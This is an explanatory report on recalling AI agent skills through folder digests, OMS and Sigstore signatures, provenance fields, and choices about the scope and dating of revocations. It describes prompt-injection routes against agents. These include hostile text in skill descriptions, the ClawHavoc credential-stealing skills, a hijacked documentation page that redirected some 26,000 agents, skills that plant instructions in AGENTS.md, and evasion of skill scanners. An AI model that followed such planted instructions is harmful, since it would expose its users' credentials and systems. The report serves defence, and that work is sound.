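# Recalling AI agent skills: signing, provenance, revocation and expiry

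## What an agent skill is and what a recall has to achieve

An agent skill is a folder of instructions and supporting files that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. A skill might hold a company's procedure for checking invoices, or a method for extracting tables from PDF files. The agent is a language model running inside a program called a runtime, such as Claude Code or Codex, which lets the model read files, run commands and use the network. Users can write their own skills or install them from registries such as ClawHub and skills.sh, which list skills for download.

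Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. By October 2026, more than 70 agent platforms had adopted it, publishers had released 1 million skills, and users had installed nearly 280 million, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026).

A recall is an attempt to get a skill out of use after it turns out to be dangerous or wrong. It is harder than taking down a web page, because installing a skill copies its files to the user's machine, where they keep working after the registry removes the original.

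### The folder and its three loading stages

A small skill for checking invoices could look like this:

```
invoice-check/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── totals.py
└── references/
    └── tax-rates.md
```

Only SKILL.md is compulsory. Its contents might be:

```
---
name: invoice-check
description: Checks supplier invoices for arithmetic and
  tax errors. Use when someone asks for an invoice review.
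metadata:
  version: "1.2"
---
Run scripts/totals.py on the invoice and compare the result
with the printed total. If the tax looks wrong, find the
rate in references/tax-rates.md. List every discrepancy.
Do not edit the invoice.
```

The lines between the dashes are the frontmatter, a short block of labelled fields. Everything below is the body, which can be any text that helps the agent.

The runtime loads a skill in stages to save space in the model's context window (the text it can take in at one time). At start-up, it loads only the name and description of each installed skill. These take about 100 tokens, or word fragments, per skill, according to Agent Skills' *Specification*. When the model judges that a task fits the description, the runtime adds the whole body to the context. Extra files are loaded last, and only when needed. In the example, the model would open the tax table only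 if the tax looked wrong. Agent Skills' overview page calls these stages discovery, activation and execution.

Each stage matters for a recall. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, point out that the model receives the description at start-up even if the skill is never used, so hostile text in the description can act once the skill is installed. Blocking the skill only at activation is therefore too late. They also note that when the agent runs a bundled script, the model sees only the script's output, not its source code. The model's own judgement is therefore a poor substitute for a recall.

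The Agent Skills implementation guide advises developers of local runtimes to scan the disk at the start of each session, looking in the current project and the user's home directory for folders that contain a SKILL.md file. The steps it lists don't include contacting a registry or checking a signature. The guide also recommends a common location, `.agents/skills/`, so that a skill installed through one runtime is visible to the others on the same machine.

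Agents that run in the cloud are a partial exception. They cannot read the user's disk, so their operators have to supply skills another way, such as from a configuration repository or through uploads. A working group at the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, is experimenting with serving skills over the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. If the runtime fetched a skill from the server each time it was needed, the server's operator could withdraw the skill by removing it there. In the group's early experiments, models often ignored skills offered this way, and the group has yet to settle how trust should work.

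### Digests, keys, signatures and revocation

Recall schemes use tools from cryptography, the most basic of which is the digest, a short fixed-length value computed from a skill's bytes. In *Agent Skills Has No Integrity Layer. We Built One*, a post from a vendor of such tools, Pico describes one way to compute a digest for a whole folder, which is to take the digest of every file, list the results in order of file path, and take the digest of that list. In the vendor's demonstration, adding one byte to a README file changed the folder's digest.

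Anyone can compute a digest, so it doesn't show who made the skill. To show that, a publisher needs a key pair, which is two mathematically linked values. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Signing software combines the private key with the digest to make a signature, and anyone who has the public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed that digest.

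Checking a signed skill takes two steps, and a careless verifier can skip one. It must check that the signature matches the digest recorded at signing, and that the folder on disk still produces that digest. In Pico's demonstration, the signature still verified after the extra byte was added to the README because the signed record had not changed, and only recomputing the digest revealed the change.

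A public key is just a number, so the user also needs a reason to connect it with a particular publisher. A certificate provides one because it is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party. The verifier also checks the certificate's signature and traces it back to a trust anchor, which is a certificate or key it accepts in advance. The chip maker NVIDIA signs skills this way. According to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the signature covers everything in the folder except the signature file, and strict verification should fail if someone later adds a file.

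None of this shows that a skill is safe. A publisher can sign malware, and a thief who has the private key can produce signatures that pass every check. The remedy is a revocation, a signed statement that users must no longer trust a particular skill, version or key. A signature can travel inside every copy of the skill's folder, and a machine that already has the trust anchor can check it offline. A revocation is harder to deliver because it does not exist yet when the user installs the skill, so it has to be sent to the machine separately.

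### Reasons to recall a skill

The most obvious reason to recall a skill is that it is malicious. In early 2026, attackers uploaded at least 1,184 malicious skills to ClawHub in a campaign that researchers named ClawHavoc. Li and colleagues report that the skills came from twelve publisher accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. The skills collected passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. In a case like this, the recall has to remove every version, and nobody with a legitimate interest will object.

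Malicious content can also be outside the skill's folder. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security built a skill that sent agents to a documentation page the researchers controlled. They added hostile content to the page only after the skill had passed review and gained users, and they took control of more than 26,000 agents. Because the skill's own files never changed, a revocation naming their digest would have matched every copy, but scanning the folder would not have given anyone a reason to issue one.

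A second reason for a recall is that an attacker has taken over an honest publisher's account or repository. The attacker's version then reaches people who already trust the source as a routine update. According to Li and colleagues, the user's original approval applies to the skill's identity, not its specific contents, so it carries over to the altered version. The security firm SafeDep, whose analysis they cite, considers this a primary route of attack on skills, based on the long record of similar takeovers at npm and PyPI, the main package registries for JavaScript and Python. The recall has to be selective in this case, because versions from before the takeover may be sound even though the publisher's signing key may no longer be safe to use.

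Many skills are simply defective. One audit cited by Li and colleagues scanned 42,447 skills and found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. Attackers can exploit some defects without changing the skill. For example, language models sometimes write scripts that depend on software packages that do not exist, and an attacker who registers the missing name gets code onto the machine the next time the script runs. Other defects only make the agent worse at its job. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which human-curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while agent-generated skills lowered them by 1.3 points. An average loss of that size would not justify recalling any one skill, but it does suggest that skills need a retirement process even when no attacker is involved. *SoK* includes retirement in its account of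 a skill's life cycle.

The last reason concerns skills that work as intended. Suppose a skill sets out a tested procedure for something harmful, such as breaking into a certain kind of system. A developer can train the next model to refuse such requests, but that training doesn't change the skill's folder. The scripts still run, and the skill's owner can give the instructions to a different model. The benchmark results provide some support for this concern. Jiang and colleagues note that a smaller model with curated skills can outperform a larger one without them, so part of the ability evidently lies in the files. The argument is based on how the format works, not on a recorded incident, and a model that refuses to follow the instructions does reduce the harm wherever people use that model. Users are also least likely to help with a recall in this case, because they may want to keep the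 skill.

### Delisting, yanking, disabling and erasing

People often use "removed" for four different acts, only two of which affect a copy that already exists.

| Act | Who can do it | Effect on new installs | Effect on existing copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting | The registry | Stops them from that registry | None |
| Yanking | The registry or publisher | Steers them away from one version; projects pinned to it can still fetch it | None |
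| Disabling | The user, an administrator or the runtime | None elsewhere | The files stay, but that runtime stops offering the skill |
| Erasing | Anyone with write access to the disk | None elsewhere | The files go; changes the skill made earlier remain |

Yanking comes from package registries, where it keeps existing projects from suddenly breaking. It depends on reliable version numbers and pins (settings that hold a user to one exact version). The skill format has no dedicated version field. Publishers can write a version under `metadata`, as in the invoice example, but a registry that yanks skills has to keep its own record of which contents belong to which version.

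Disabling a skill may not stop an agent from using it. The guide from Agent Skills advises runtimes to leave disabled skills out of the list that the model sees, but disabling a skill in one runtime does not disable it in another that scans the same shared folder. If the model opens skills with its ordinary file-reading tool, hiding a skill from the list also does not prevent the model from reading its file. The guide also recommends that runtimes keep the text of activated skills when they trim a long conversation, so a skill disabled mid-session can continue to influence the agent until the session ends.

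Deleting a skill's folder leaves the skill's text in any open session that has loaded it, and can also leave lasting damage. Li and colleagues describe skills that write instructions into files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which agents read at start-up. Those instructions remain after the skill is deleted, and the agent cannot tell them from lines the user wrote. If the skill was part of a project's repository, the next person to clone that repository still gets the skill.

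A recall therefore has to delist or yank the skill to prevent new copies, and then disable or erase it on each machine that has one. Registries control only the first step. After a campaign on skills.sh in July 2026, the hosting platforms removed the malicious entries within twelve hours of notification, but the installed copies remained on users' machines. A revocation is the message meant to link the two steps by giving the runtime a reason to disable a skill that the user installed in good faith.

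### What the specification defines today

The standard includes very little of this machinery. In *Agent Skills*, the software developer Willison (2025) called the specification tiny and heavily under-specified when it came out. In late October 2026 Agent Skills still listed six frontmatter fields: the required `name` and `description`, and the optional `license`, `compatibility`, `metadata` and `allowed-tools`. None of them is for a signature, a digest, an expiry date or a revocation address. The project's validation tool checks that the frontmatter is valid and follows the naming rules. In May 2026 the Agent Skills site had nine documentation pages, none of them about signing or revocation.

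Li and colleagues conclude that the framework has no way to deliver a revocation to an installed copy of a skill, and that fixing this would require a revocation channel, which the specification does not define. They think registries could require signing under the existing format, but that tying a user's approval to one exact digest would need changes to both the specification and the runtimes.

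Outside groups have begun to supply some of the missing pieces, such as NVIDIA's signature file. *Agent Skills discovery*, from specification.website, describes a draft, led by the internet company Cloudflare, for a published index of skills with a digest for each. An installer can use the digest to confirm that it downloaded the right bytes, but the digest has no effect on an installed copy whose runtime never checks the index again. Pico's scheme goes further by putting a revocation address in the signed record. However, it asks users' software to check that address at installation, so it misses any skill revoked later.

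A publisher could put an expiry date under `metadata`, which accepts arbitrary entries, but no runtime would have to read it. Support already varies for the `allowed-tools` field, which lists the tools a skill may use. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tool use, while Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it. New recall fields would need a rule about what a runtime must do with them.

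Such a rule would now need agreement at the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Accounts differ on when the foundation took over the skills standard. Li and colleagues, in a paper dated August 2026, describe the transfer as already complete, but Anthropic announced the donation on 22 October 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced its acceptance the same day. The earlier date may come from confusion with the Model Context Protocol, which was one of the foundation's launch projects in December 2025, the same month Anthropic opened the skills standard. Anthropic has proposed that work begin with a roadmap that covers versioned releases, a formal process for proposals, and security guidance for people who write and install skills, but not signing or revocation.

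## Signing a skill and recording where it came from

Before a runtime can act on a revocation, it has to work out whether the revocation applies to the skill folder on its disk, and the skill's name is a poor guide. According to ramimac's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, skill names have no namespaces, so two publishers can use the same one, and anyone can call a skill "official" or "verified". A recall needs an identifier that depends only on the skill's contents. It also needs a record of who released the skill and what went into it, so that the people running the recall can find the affected skills if they start with a compromised account or a bad software package.

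### A digest for the whole folder

The invoice-check skill has three files. Its folder digest, or root digest, is the digest of a list that gives each file's path and digest in a fixed order. Programs usually compute these digests with a function called SHA-256, which always outputs 64 hexadecimal digits.

Suppose someone changes a rate in the tax table from 20% to 25%, a one-byte edit. The table below shows the effect, using made-up digests shortened to six digits.

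| Item | Original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | 4b1e09 | 4b1e09 |
| references/tax-rates.md | c70a52 | e5914b |
| scripts/totals.py | 19fd8e | 19fd8e |
| Root digest of the list | 8d36b7 | 02c9fa |

Changing only one line of the list produces an unrelated root. SHA-256 does this even with tiny inputs. For example, the digest of "a" begins with ca978112, and the digest of "b" begins with 3e23e816. To tamper with the skill without changing the root, an attacker would have to find a different file with the same digest, which SHA-256 is designed to make infeasible.

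On most Linux machines, the following command computes the digest if no path contains a space. It leaves out the signature file, which does not exist yet when the publisher runs the command.

```
cd invoice-check
find . -type f ! -path ./skill.oms.sig | LC_ALL=C sort |
  xargs sha256sum | sha256sum
```

Two programs get the same root only if they agree on every detail of the list. A program that sorts capitals first puts SKILL.md at the top, while one that ignores case puts it at the bottom and gets a different root. The list must also include the paths, or someone could rename a file without changing the root as long as the order stayed the same. The programs also need a shared rule for symbolic links (files that only point to other files) and for hidden folders such as `.git`. Using a skill can change its folder too, because Python often saves compiled copies of imported modules in a new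 folder beside them.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, deals with the same problem for machine learning models, which also consist of many files. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends converting the list to an agreed layout, called a canonical form, before signing it. A root digest computed at that point lets different documents refer to the model by one value. A recall notice could identify a skill in the same way, but it would have to name the method and the digest function as well as the value.

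### Version numbers, tags, commits and digests

Most skills come from repositories that use Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. Git offers two more ways to name a release. A tag is a readable label, such as v1.2.0, that points to a saved state of the repository, and a commit hash is a digest that identifies that state.

| Identifier | Can it later refer to different contents? | Can a machine work it out from a loose copy of the folder? |
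|---|---|---|
| Version string | Yes, if the publisher reuses it | Only by trusting a label in the file |
| Git tag | Yes, if someone moves the tag | No |
| Commit hash | No | No |
| Directory digest | No | Yes |

According to documentation from Astro, the web-framework project behind a skill installer called rosie, rewriting an existing tag is one of the most common ways attackers swap a popular release for a compromised one. Rosie records the commit hash behind each tag at installation. If the tag later points to a different commit, rosie reports the change as high severity but allows the update, since the publisher may have moved the tag to deliver a security fix. A recall that named only the tag would be ambiguous, because users who installed the same tag on different days may have different files.

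A commit hash identifies an exact version of the whole repository, so in a repository of fifty skills it changes whenever anyone edits any of them. One bad skill can stay unchanged through hundreds of commits, and a recall would have to list them all or give the first and last. A machine also can't recompute the commit hash from a folder that someone has copied out of the repository. Git computes a separate hash for each directory, called a tree hash, which avoids the first problem.

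The directory digest is the best identifier for automatic matching because a machine can compute it from the files alone, but it is too exact. For example, Git can convert line endings when it copies text files to a Windows machine, which changes the digest even though the skill's instructions read the same. A recall notice can partly compensate by listing the digests of individual files, so that a harmful script still matches after someone edits the SKILL.md beside it. Commits and tags are also worth including for people investigating the skill.

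A lockfile records these identifiers on the user's side, listing the exact version or digest of everything installed. Software developers have long used lockfiles to make sure that colleagues get the same packages. In a recall, lockfiles also serve as an inventory, so an administrator who learns the digest of a bad skill can search the organisation's lockfiles for it before checking individual machines.

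*We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a lockfile at the small firm Workloft that records one digest for each of 60 skills, plugins and local packages. A daily check recomputes the digests in about six seconds and reports which files have changed. In the firm's own test, the check gave the right result in all ten planted cases, including an edit that kept the file's size and faked its timestamp. In a comparison, an older scan that looked at only a few instruction files missed all six changes.

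Comparing digests catches any change to the files it covers, so the perfect score is unsurprising. The check cannot flag a skill that was already malicious when the firm first recorded it. Workloft also does not accept a changed skill for 14 days unless someone overrides the rule with a written reason. This gives the community time to notice a bad update, but it delays a publisher's fix too, so a recall that ships a corrected version would need the override.

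*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a research tool whose lockfile adds version constraints, a trust score and the result of a security analysis to each entry. The lockfile also has fields for signed statements, but the tool does not yet sign anything.

### NVIDIA's signature file

A lockfile records what a machine installed, but it gives no evidence of who released the skill. A signature provides that evidence. NVIDIA signs its skills in the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, which an industry working group originally designed for machine learning models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that covers a list of all the files and their digests. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to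 repackage anything. This suits a skill folder as well as a model, though NVIDIA still describes its signing of skills as a public experiment.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains how the signing program builds the file:

1. It computes a digest for each file and lists the paths with their digests.
2. It puts the list into an in-toto statement, a common format for signed statements about software.
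3. It signs the statement with the publisher's private key and places both in an envelope.
4. It adds the public key or certificates that a verifier will need and saves the result.

Signing the list also ties the files together. Red Hat points out that if a publisher signed each file separately, users could mix files from different releases and every signature would still be valid. An old script with a known flaw could then be combined with a new SKILL.md without causing an error.

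For an NVIDIA skill, the finished signature is a file called `skill.oms.sig` at the top of the folder. A user checks it with an open-source program, giving the skill's folder, the signature file and a certificate from NVIDIA that serves as the trust anchor:

```
model_signing verify certificate example-skill \
  --certificate-chain nv-agent-root-cert.pem \
  --signature example-skill/skill.oms.sig
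```

The program checks both the signature and the files on disk. In Red Hat's example, deleting one configuration file from a signed model causes verification to fail with a signature mismatch. CoSAI advises running this check after download and again just before use, since files can change in between.

By default, verification is strict and rejects a folder with added files, but the option `--ignore-unsigned-files` makes the program accept them. NVIDIA recommends the strict setting for production in its documentation, yet both sample commands in its announcement of verified skills include the looser option. An added file can change what a correctly signed Python script does, because Python looks in the script's own folder first when the script imports a module. A scheme that relies on signatures should use strict checking and keep temporary files outside the skill's folder.

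The command also doesn't specify which skill or version the user expects, a gap that matters more for recalls. An old NVIDIA release with a known flaw keeps its signature, so it passes just as the current release does, as long as the certificate is still acceptable.

Neither the OMS format, as Maruseac and colleagues describe it, nor NVIDIA's instructions defines a way to revoke a signature or a signed skill. None of the verification command's three inputs is a revocation list. Because NVIDIA uses certificates, it could in principle publish a list of certificates to stop trusting, but that would affect every skill signed under them. The OMS format reserves a section for extra fields, which could hold the address of a revocation list. As of June 2025, support for that section was planned but not yet available.

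### Sigstore's short-lived certificates

NVIDIA's approach depends on a long-lived private key that the company must protect. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, removes the need for such a key. OMS supports Sigstore as an alternative to certificates, so a skill publisher could use it with the same file format. The steps below combine Sigstore's *Threat Model* and Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore*.

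1. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, which issues a token as proof.
2. The signing program creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that connects the key to the publisher's account.
4. The program signs the skill's digest and sends the digest, signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log, which returns a signed timestamp.
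5. The program saves the signature, certificate and log details in one file for users to check.

A verifier must be given the account that should have signed the skill. It then checks that Fulcio issued the certificate to that account, that the signature matches the skill, and that the log recorded the signature while the certificate was valid. The signing program doesn't keep the temporary key, so a thief who breaks into the publisher's computer a month later won't find it there.

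Sigstore designed Fulcio this way to avoid revoking certificates, which it considers hard to do at scale. Experience with similar services suggests that the approach works for keys. A 2026 draft at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes signing services that create a new key and certificate for every signature, and reports that almost no certificates have been revoked after millions of signatures.

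A skill does not expire when its short-lived signing certificate does, though someone designing a recall might assume so. The verifier checks only whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. If it was, the signature stays valid after the certificate expires, even if the skill signed in those few minutes was malware. The log entry is also permanent.

Sigstore therefore leaves the revocation of a signed skill to whoever verifies it. Sigstore's *Don’t Panic* gives the example of a company that checks software images before running them on its servers. If an attacker has taken over a developer's account, the company removes that account from its list of accepted signers. If only one image is bad, the company adds the image's digest to a blocklist, which its software consults before checking the signature. Without the blocklist, the image would still count as valid. A later Sigstore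 post recommends, as a general rule, revoking artifacts rather than keys.

These methods work in the example because the company controls the one checkpoint that every image has to pass. According to the post, the company can ignore long revocation lists and offline checks because it can reliably deploy that checkpoint. A skill on someone's laptop may have no checkpoint, and if it does, the blocklist still has to reach it. Sigstore has a built-in way to distribute revocations, but it covers the keys of Sigstore's own services. Sigstore relies on the identity provider to deal with stolen publisher accounts.

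The public log is useful in a recall, though. An investigator can look up a compromised account and get the digest and time of everything it signed, then ask the account's real owner which signatures are genuine. A conventional key leaves no such record, so a thief can sign malware without the publisher ever learning of it. Investigators can use the digests to identify suspect skills, but they can't use the log to find installed copies because it doesn't record who installed a skill.

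Amazon's signing service, by contrast, can revoke a single signature. According to AWS's *Revoke signatures generated by Signer*, revoking the signature on a package for Lambda, its service for running code, makes the package fail signature checks in every region of the same partition of Amazon's cloud. A container image whose signature has been revoked fails validation on deployment. Amazon can offer this because it runs both the signing service and the platform that checks the signatures, while skill publishers have no comparable control over runtimes.

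Advances in code-breaking can also make the algorithm behind either kind of signature unsafe. Trail of Bits notes that software may stay in use for 20 years while its signature becomes untrustworthy within ten. Verifiers will have to accept new algorithms, and Trail of Bits argues that the verifier's own settings should determine which ones. Some libraries for web login tokens instead read the algorithm from the token itself, and attackers got forged tokens accepted by setting it to "none".

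### Source details that GitHub writes into SKILL.md

Many skills have no signature, but some carry a simpler record of their origin. In April 2026, GitHub released `gh skill`, a command for installing skills from repositories on its site. At installation, the command writes three details into the frontmatter of SKILL.md: the source repository, the tag or other reference the user chose, and the tree hash of the source folder. When the user runs `gh skill update`, the command compares the recorded hash with the current one in the repository. The GitHub manual still describes the feature as a preview.

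The record is inside SKILL.md, the skill's main file, so it stays with the skill when people copy the folder to another project. During a recall, an administrator can search every machine for SKILL.md files that name a compromised repository and find copies that no lockfile lists.

However, the record is weak evidence of where a skill came from. Anyone who can edit SKILL.md can change the repository name or delete the record, and a malicious skill can arrive with details that credit a respected publisher. The recorded tree hash doesn't prevent this unless someone recomputes it from the files. GitHub describes the update command as comparing hashes to find changes in the repository, which is different from detecting tampering on the user's machine. A signed attestation, meaning a signed statement about a particular digest, is stronger evidence because an attacker can delete it but can't alter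 it or attach it to different files without making verification fail.

Writing to SKILL.md also conflicts with signing. NVIDIA's signature covers that file, so a signed skill should fail verification once `gh skill` has added its details, even though nobody has tampered with it. The root digest also changes, so a recall that lists the publisher's original digest would miss the installed copy. Two users who installed identical files through different tags could end up with different digests. An installer could avoid these problems by keeping its record in a lockfile outside the skill's folder. Otherwise, every verifier has to identify and remove the added lines before it computes the digest.

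GitHub also lets publishers turn on immutable releases, which even someone who takes over the repository cannot alter. The attacker could still publish a new release, but users who pinned an earlier one would keep the original files. Pinning makes a recall harder, though, because `gh skill update` skips pinned skills, so a user who pinned a defective version won't receive the corrected one.

### The provenance fields a recall needs

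CoSAI sorts signed claims about an artifact into three types. An integrity claim gives the artifact's digest. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced it. A property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. Every claim ends with "as attested by identity A", and the user has to decide whether to believe A. If a publisher signs a statement that a certain model wrote a skill, the signature proves only that the publisher made the statement.

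Who signs a release therefore matters. Package registries often sign what they distribute, but Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, explains that such a signature shows only that the download matches the upload. The registry signs a release that an attacker uploads with a stolen access token just as it signs a genuine one. Build provenance in the SLSA format, a standard for describing how software was made, is more informative because it names the source repository, the commit and the automated workflow that built the release. It would expose an upload that bypassed the project's usual workflow, but not an attack on the workflow itself.

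The table lists the fields that would help in a recall and where each could go today.

| Field | Use in a recall | Existing format |
|---|---|---|
| Root digest, with its method | Matching exact copies | Lockfiles; computable with OMS tools |
| Digest of each file | Matching copies that someone has partly edited | OMS signature |
| Signer's identity | Finding everything a compromised account released | Signing certificate; Sigstore's log |
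| Time of signing | Separating releases before and after a takeover | Sigstore's log |
| Repository, commit and workflow | Finding the affected range of versions | SLSA provenance; in part, `gh skill` frontmatter (unsigned) |
| Author and owner | Knowing whom to contact | NVIDIA's skill card |
| Dependencies | Finding skills that use a bad package | Software bill of materials; skill card |
| Generating model | Finding skills with the same model-made flaw | No dedicated field in the skill formats described here |
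| Parent skill | Finding altered copies and translations | No dedicated field in the skill formats described here |
| External addresses | Finding skills that rely on a hijacked page | No dedicated field in the skill formats described here |

NVIDIA publishes a skill card with each verified skill. The card states what the skill does, who built it, and its licence, dependencies and known limits. Under the release process in NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*, the author completes the card before signing. If the card is in the skill's folder at signing, the signature covers it, so its contents are harder to forge than the details that `gh skill` adds.

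A software bill of materials is a list of a product's components. SkillFortify can produce one for skills in CycloneDX, an established format. If a shared package has a fault, one search of these lists can find every skill that declares it. But skills also use packages without declaring them. An instruction to install a package may appear only as a sentence in SKILL.md, where a tool that reads formal dependency lists could miss it.

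The generating model is harder to record. Recording it matters because a model can repeat the same mistake in many skills, such as naming a package that doesn't exist, and investigators will then want to find everything that model wrote. SLSA provenance doesn't help much because it describes how an automated workflow packaged the files. The important step for a skill is usually the writing, which may have happened in a chat window long before. An internet draft by Sharif proposes signing each model output to tie it to the exact model version. If AI companies adopted something like this, a publisher could include the signed output as proof. Until then, readers would have to trust what the publisher enters in this field, and the field would be incomplete for skills that people and models wrote together.

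If someone translates a flawed skill and publishes it under a new name, the copy's digests won't match any in the original recall. CoSAI describes a solution for models, in which anyone who modifies a model adds a new signature that extends the record of its ancestry. Skill publishers could do the same by adding a parent field, containing the parent's root digest, to a signed statement. This would help with honest copies, which are probably the majority when the original is defective rather than malicious, but an attacker who republishes malware will leave the field blank.

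The fields can be split across more than one file. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean's proposal to Sigstore's model-signing project, points out that the signature, the build provenance and the bill of materials can all be in-toto statements. In ralphbean's companion proposal, *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, each statement refers to the model's root digest, so the statements stay connected as the model moves between systems. For skills, this would let a publisher or a security firm add a statement about an existing release without changing the folder or its signature.

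### Risks that a valid signature leaves open

NVIDIA signs a skill after security scanning and testing, and says the signature shows that the published skill is the one its reviewers saw. The skill may still be unsafe, because the review may have missed something or not covered every file. NVIDIA's security scanner currently checks only part of the skill's folder, leaving out evaluation files, while the signature covers the whole folder. Scanners also make mistakes. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits got skills past the detector on ClawHub, a scanner from Cisco and all three scanners connected to skills.sh.

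A signature also covers only the files in the skill's folder, and an agent may fetch other content when it uses the skill. Air Security relied on this gap in a June 2026 test, in which it replaced an outside web page that its skill pointed to. If the firm had signed the skill, the signature would have stayed valid after the change. The Hacker News treats the scale of the test with caution because the figure of about 26,000 agents comes only from the firm, which was launching its own skill marketplace. The payload only collected users' email addresses. The method works regardless of how many agents the test reached, and The Hacker News reports that real attackers had used it for months.

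Software packages create the same problem. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* describes a skill with a harmless script that uses an outside package without specifying a version. Each time the script runs, a tool downloads the newest version of the package. Whoever controls the package can later release a harmful version, and the unchanged skill will run it. SafeDep recommends specifying exact versions. Checking a digest for each package would be stricter, because it would also detect a package replaced under the same version number.

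Publishers can close part of the gap by moving outside material into the folder. The signature then covers documentation copied into `references/` and a file that pins every package to a digest. Some skills have to fetch live content, such as current exchange rates, which a signature made in advance cannot cover. If those skills included a signed list of the addresses they use, investigators could find the ones that depend on a hijacked page and revoke them by digest.

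## Deciding what to revoke, from what date, and who decides

A revocation can apply to one folder digest, one version of a skill, everything signed with a publisher's key, or everything from a source such as an account or registry. Attackers can easily get around a narrow revocation, while a broad one also disables skills that have nothing wrong with them. Revoking a stolen key also requires choosing the date from which its signatures stop being trusted, because the owner's signatures from before the theft are genuine. Whoever makes these choices can switch off other people's software, so a recall scheme needs rules about who decides and how to challenge their decisions.

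### What the ClawHavoc counts measure

The ClawHavoc attack on ClawHub is a useful test case because two security firms published detailed figures. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) examined all 2,857 skills then on the registry and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* counts 1,184 malicious packages up to 5 February, from twelve accounts. The largest account, hightower6eu, had 677 of them.

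Koi examined the skills available at the time, while Antiy went through ClawHub's history, including packages the registry had already removed. Antiy also discusses skills Koi kept separate from the main campaign, such as a fake weather tool that stole access keys. So the 1,184 is better read as the number of malicious packages Antiy found in ClawHub's history than as the size of one campaign.

### Four targets for a revocation

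| Target | What it catches | Innocent work it disables | How a bad publisher can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digest | Exact copies of one folder | None, if the folder is malicious | Change one byte and publish again |
| One version | Copies of one release | Any sound parts of that release | Publish the same code under a new number or name |
| A publisher's key | Everything signed with the key, including skills nobody has examined | The publisher's honest skills | Get another key or certificate |
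| Everything from a source | All skills from an account, repository or registry, signed or not | Every honest skill from that source | Move to another account or registry |

Revoking single digests would have worked badly against ClawHavoc. Koi's list includes 17 skills whose names are "google-workspace" followed by five random characters. A skill's name is part of its SKILL.md file, so each copy would normally have a different digest, even if the attacker changed nothing else. Listing the digests of individual files would not help much either, because the harmful instructions were typically in the skill's documentation, often SKILL.md itself.

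Revoking a version makes more sense when an honest publisher has released something defective or an attacker has briefly taken over the publisher's account. Users can then go back to an earlier release. The revocation should list the version's digests as well as its number, since a publisher can reuse a number for different files.

Revoking a key also stops skills that nobody has examined yet, but an attacker may be able to replace the key. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Windows, where software publishers get signing certificates from companies called certificate authorities. One authority, Sectigo, revoked two certificates that an attacker had used to sign malware. The attacker then obtained 16 more from Sectigo under fake identities, and Sectigo eventually revoked only seven of those.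 Attackers on ClawHub had even less need of a particular key because, according to Antiy, the only requirement for publishing there was a GitHub account at least a week old.

For ClawHavoc, blocking accounts would have worked better. Blocking hightower6eu would have caught 57% of the packages Antiy counted, and blocking the two largest accounts would have caught 90%. Antiy also found that 60 packages from another of the twelve accounts were still available after the main clean-up, with 14,285 downloads between them. But a list of known accounts can miss some. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of ClawHub, lists suspected malicious skills from two accounts that are not among Antiy's twelve.

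Blocking all of ClawHub would have stopped every malicious skill that Koi found, but also 2,516 skills that Koi did not flag. An employer might accept that on its own machines for a few days, but blocking ClawHub for every user would be hard to justify.

The reason for the recall is the best guide to its scope. A defect usually calls for revoking a version, and a publisher who uploads malware under dozens of names calls for revoking the account. A stolen key is harder to handle because the same key has signed both honest and malicious skills.

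### Choosing the date for a stolen key

When a certificate authority revokes a Windows code-signing certificate, it sets an effective date, and signatures with a trusted timestamp from before that date remain valid. A trusted timestamp is a signed statement of when the signature was made, which an independent service can add when a publisher signs a program. As with Sigstore, the signature can then remain valid after the certificate expires.

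The timestamp has to come from someone other than the signer, because someone who steals the signing key could set their computer's clock back and make a new signature look old. The changelog for *Skillsign*, ClawHub's tool for signing skill folders, lists key revocation and "timestamp-aware verification" in version 1.1.0, but the tool's description does not mention an outside timestamping service. If the tool uses the signer's own clock, it cannot protect against backdated signatures.

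Suppose a publisher gets a certificate on day 0, a thief steals the private key on day 10, and the certificate authority publishes a revocation on day 40. In the meantime, the publisher and the thief each sign two skills. The table shows what happens to those signatures under four possible effective dates for the revocation, assuming every signature has a trusted timestamp.

| Signature | Effective from day 0 | From day 10 | From day 30 | From day 40 |
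|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 5: publisher signs skill A | Refused | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Day 12: thief signs malicious skill B | Refused | Refused | Valid | Valid |
| Day 20: publisher signs skill C | Refused | Refused | Valid | Valid |
| Day 30: thief signs malicious skill D | Refused | Refused | Refused | Valid |

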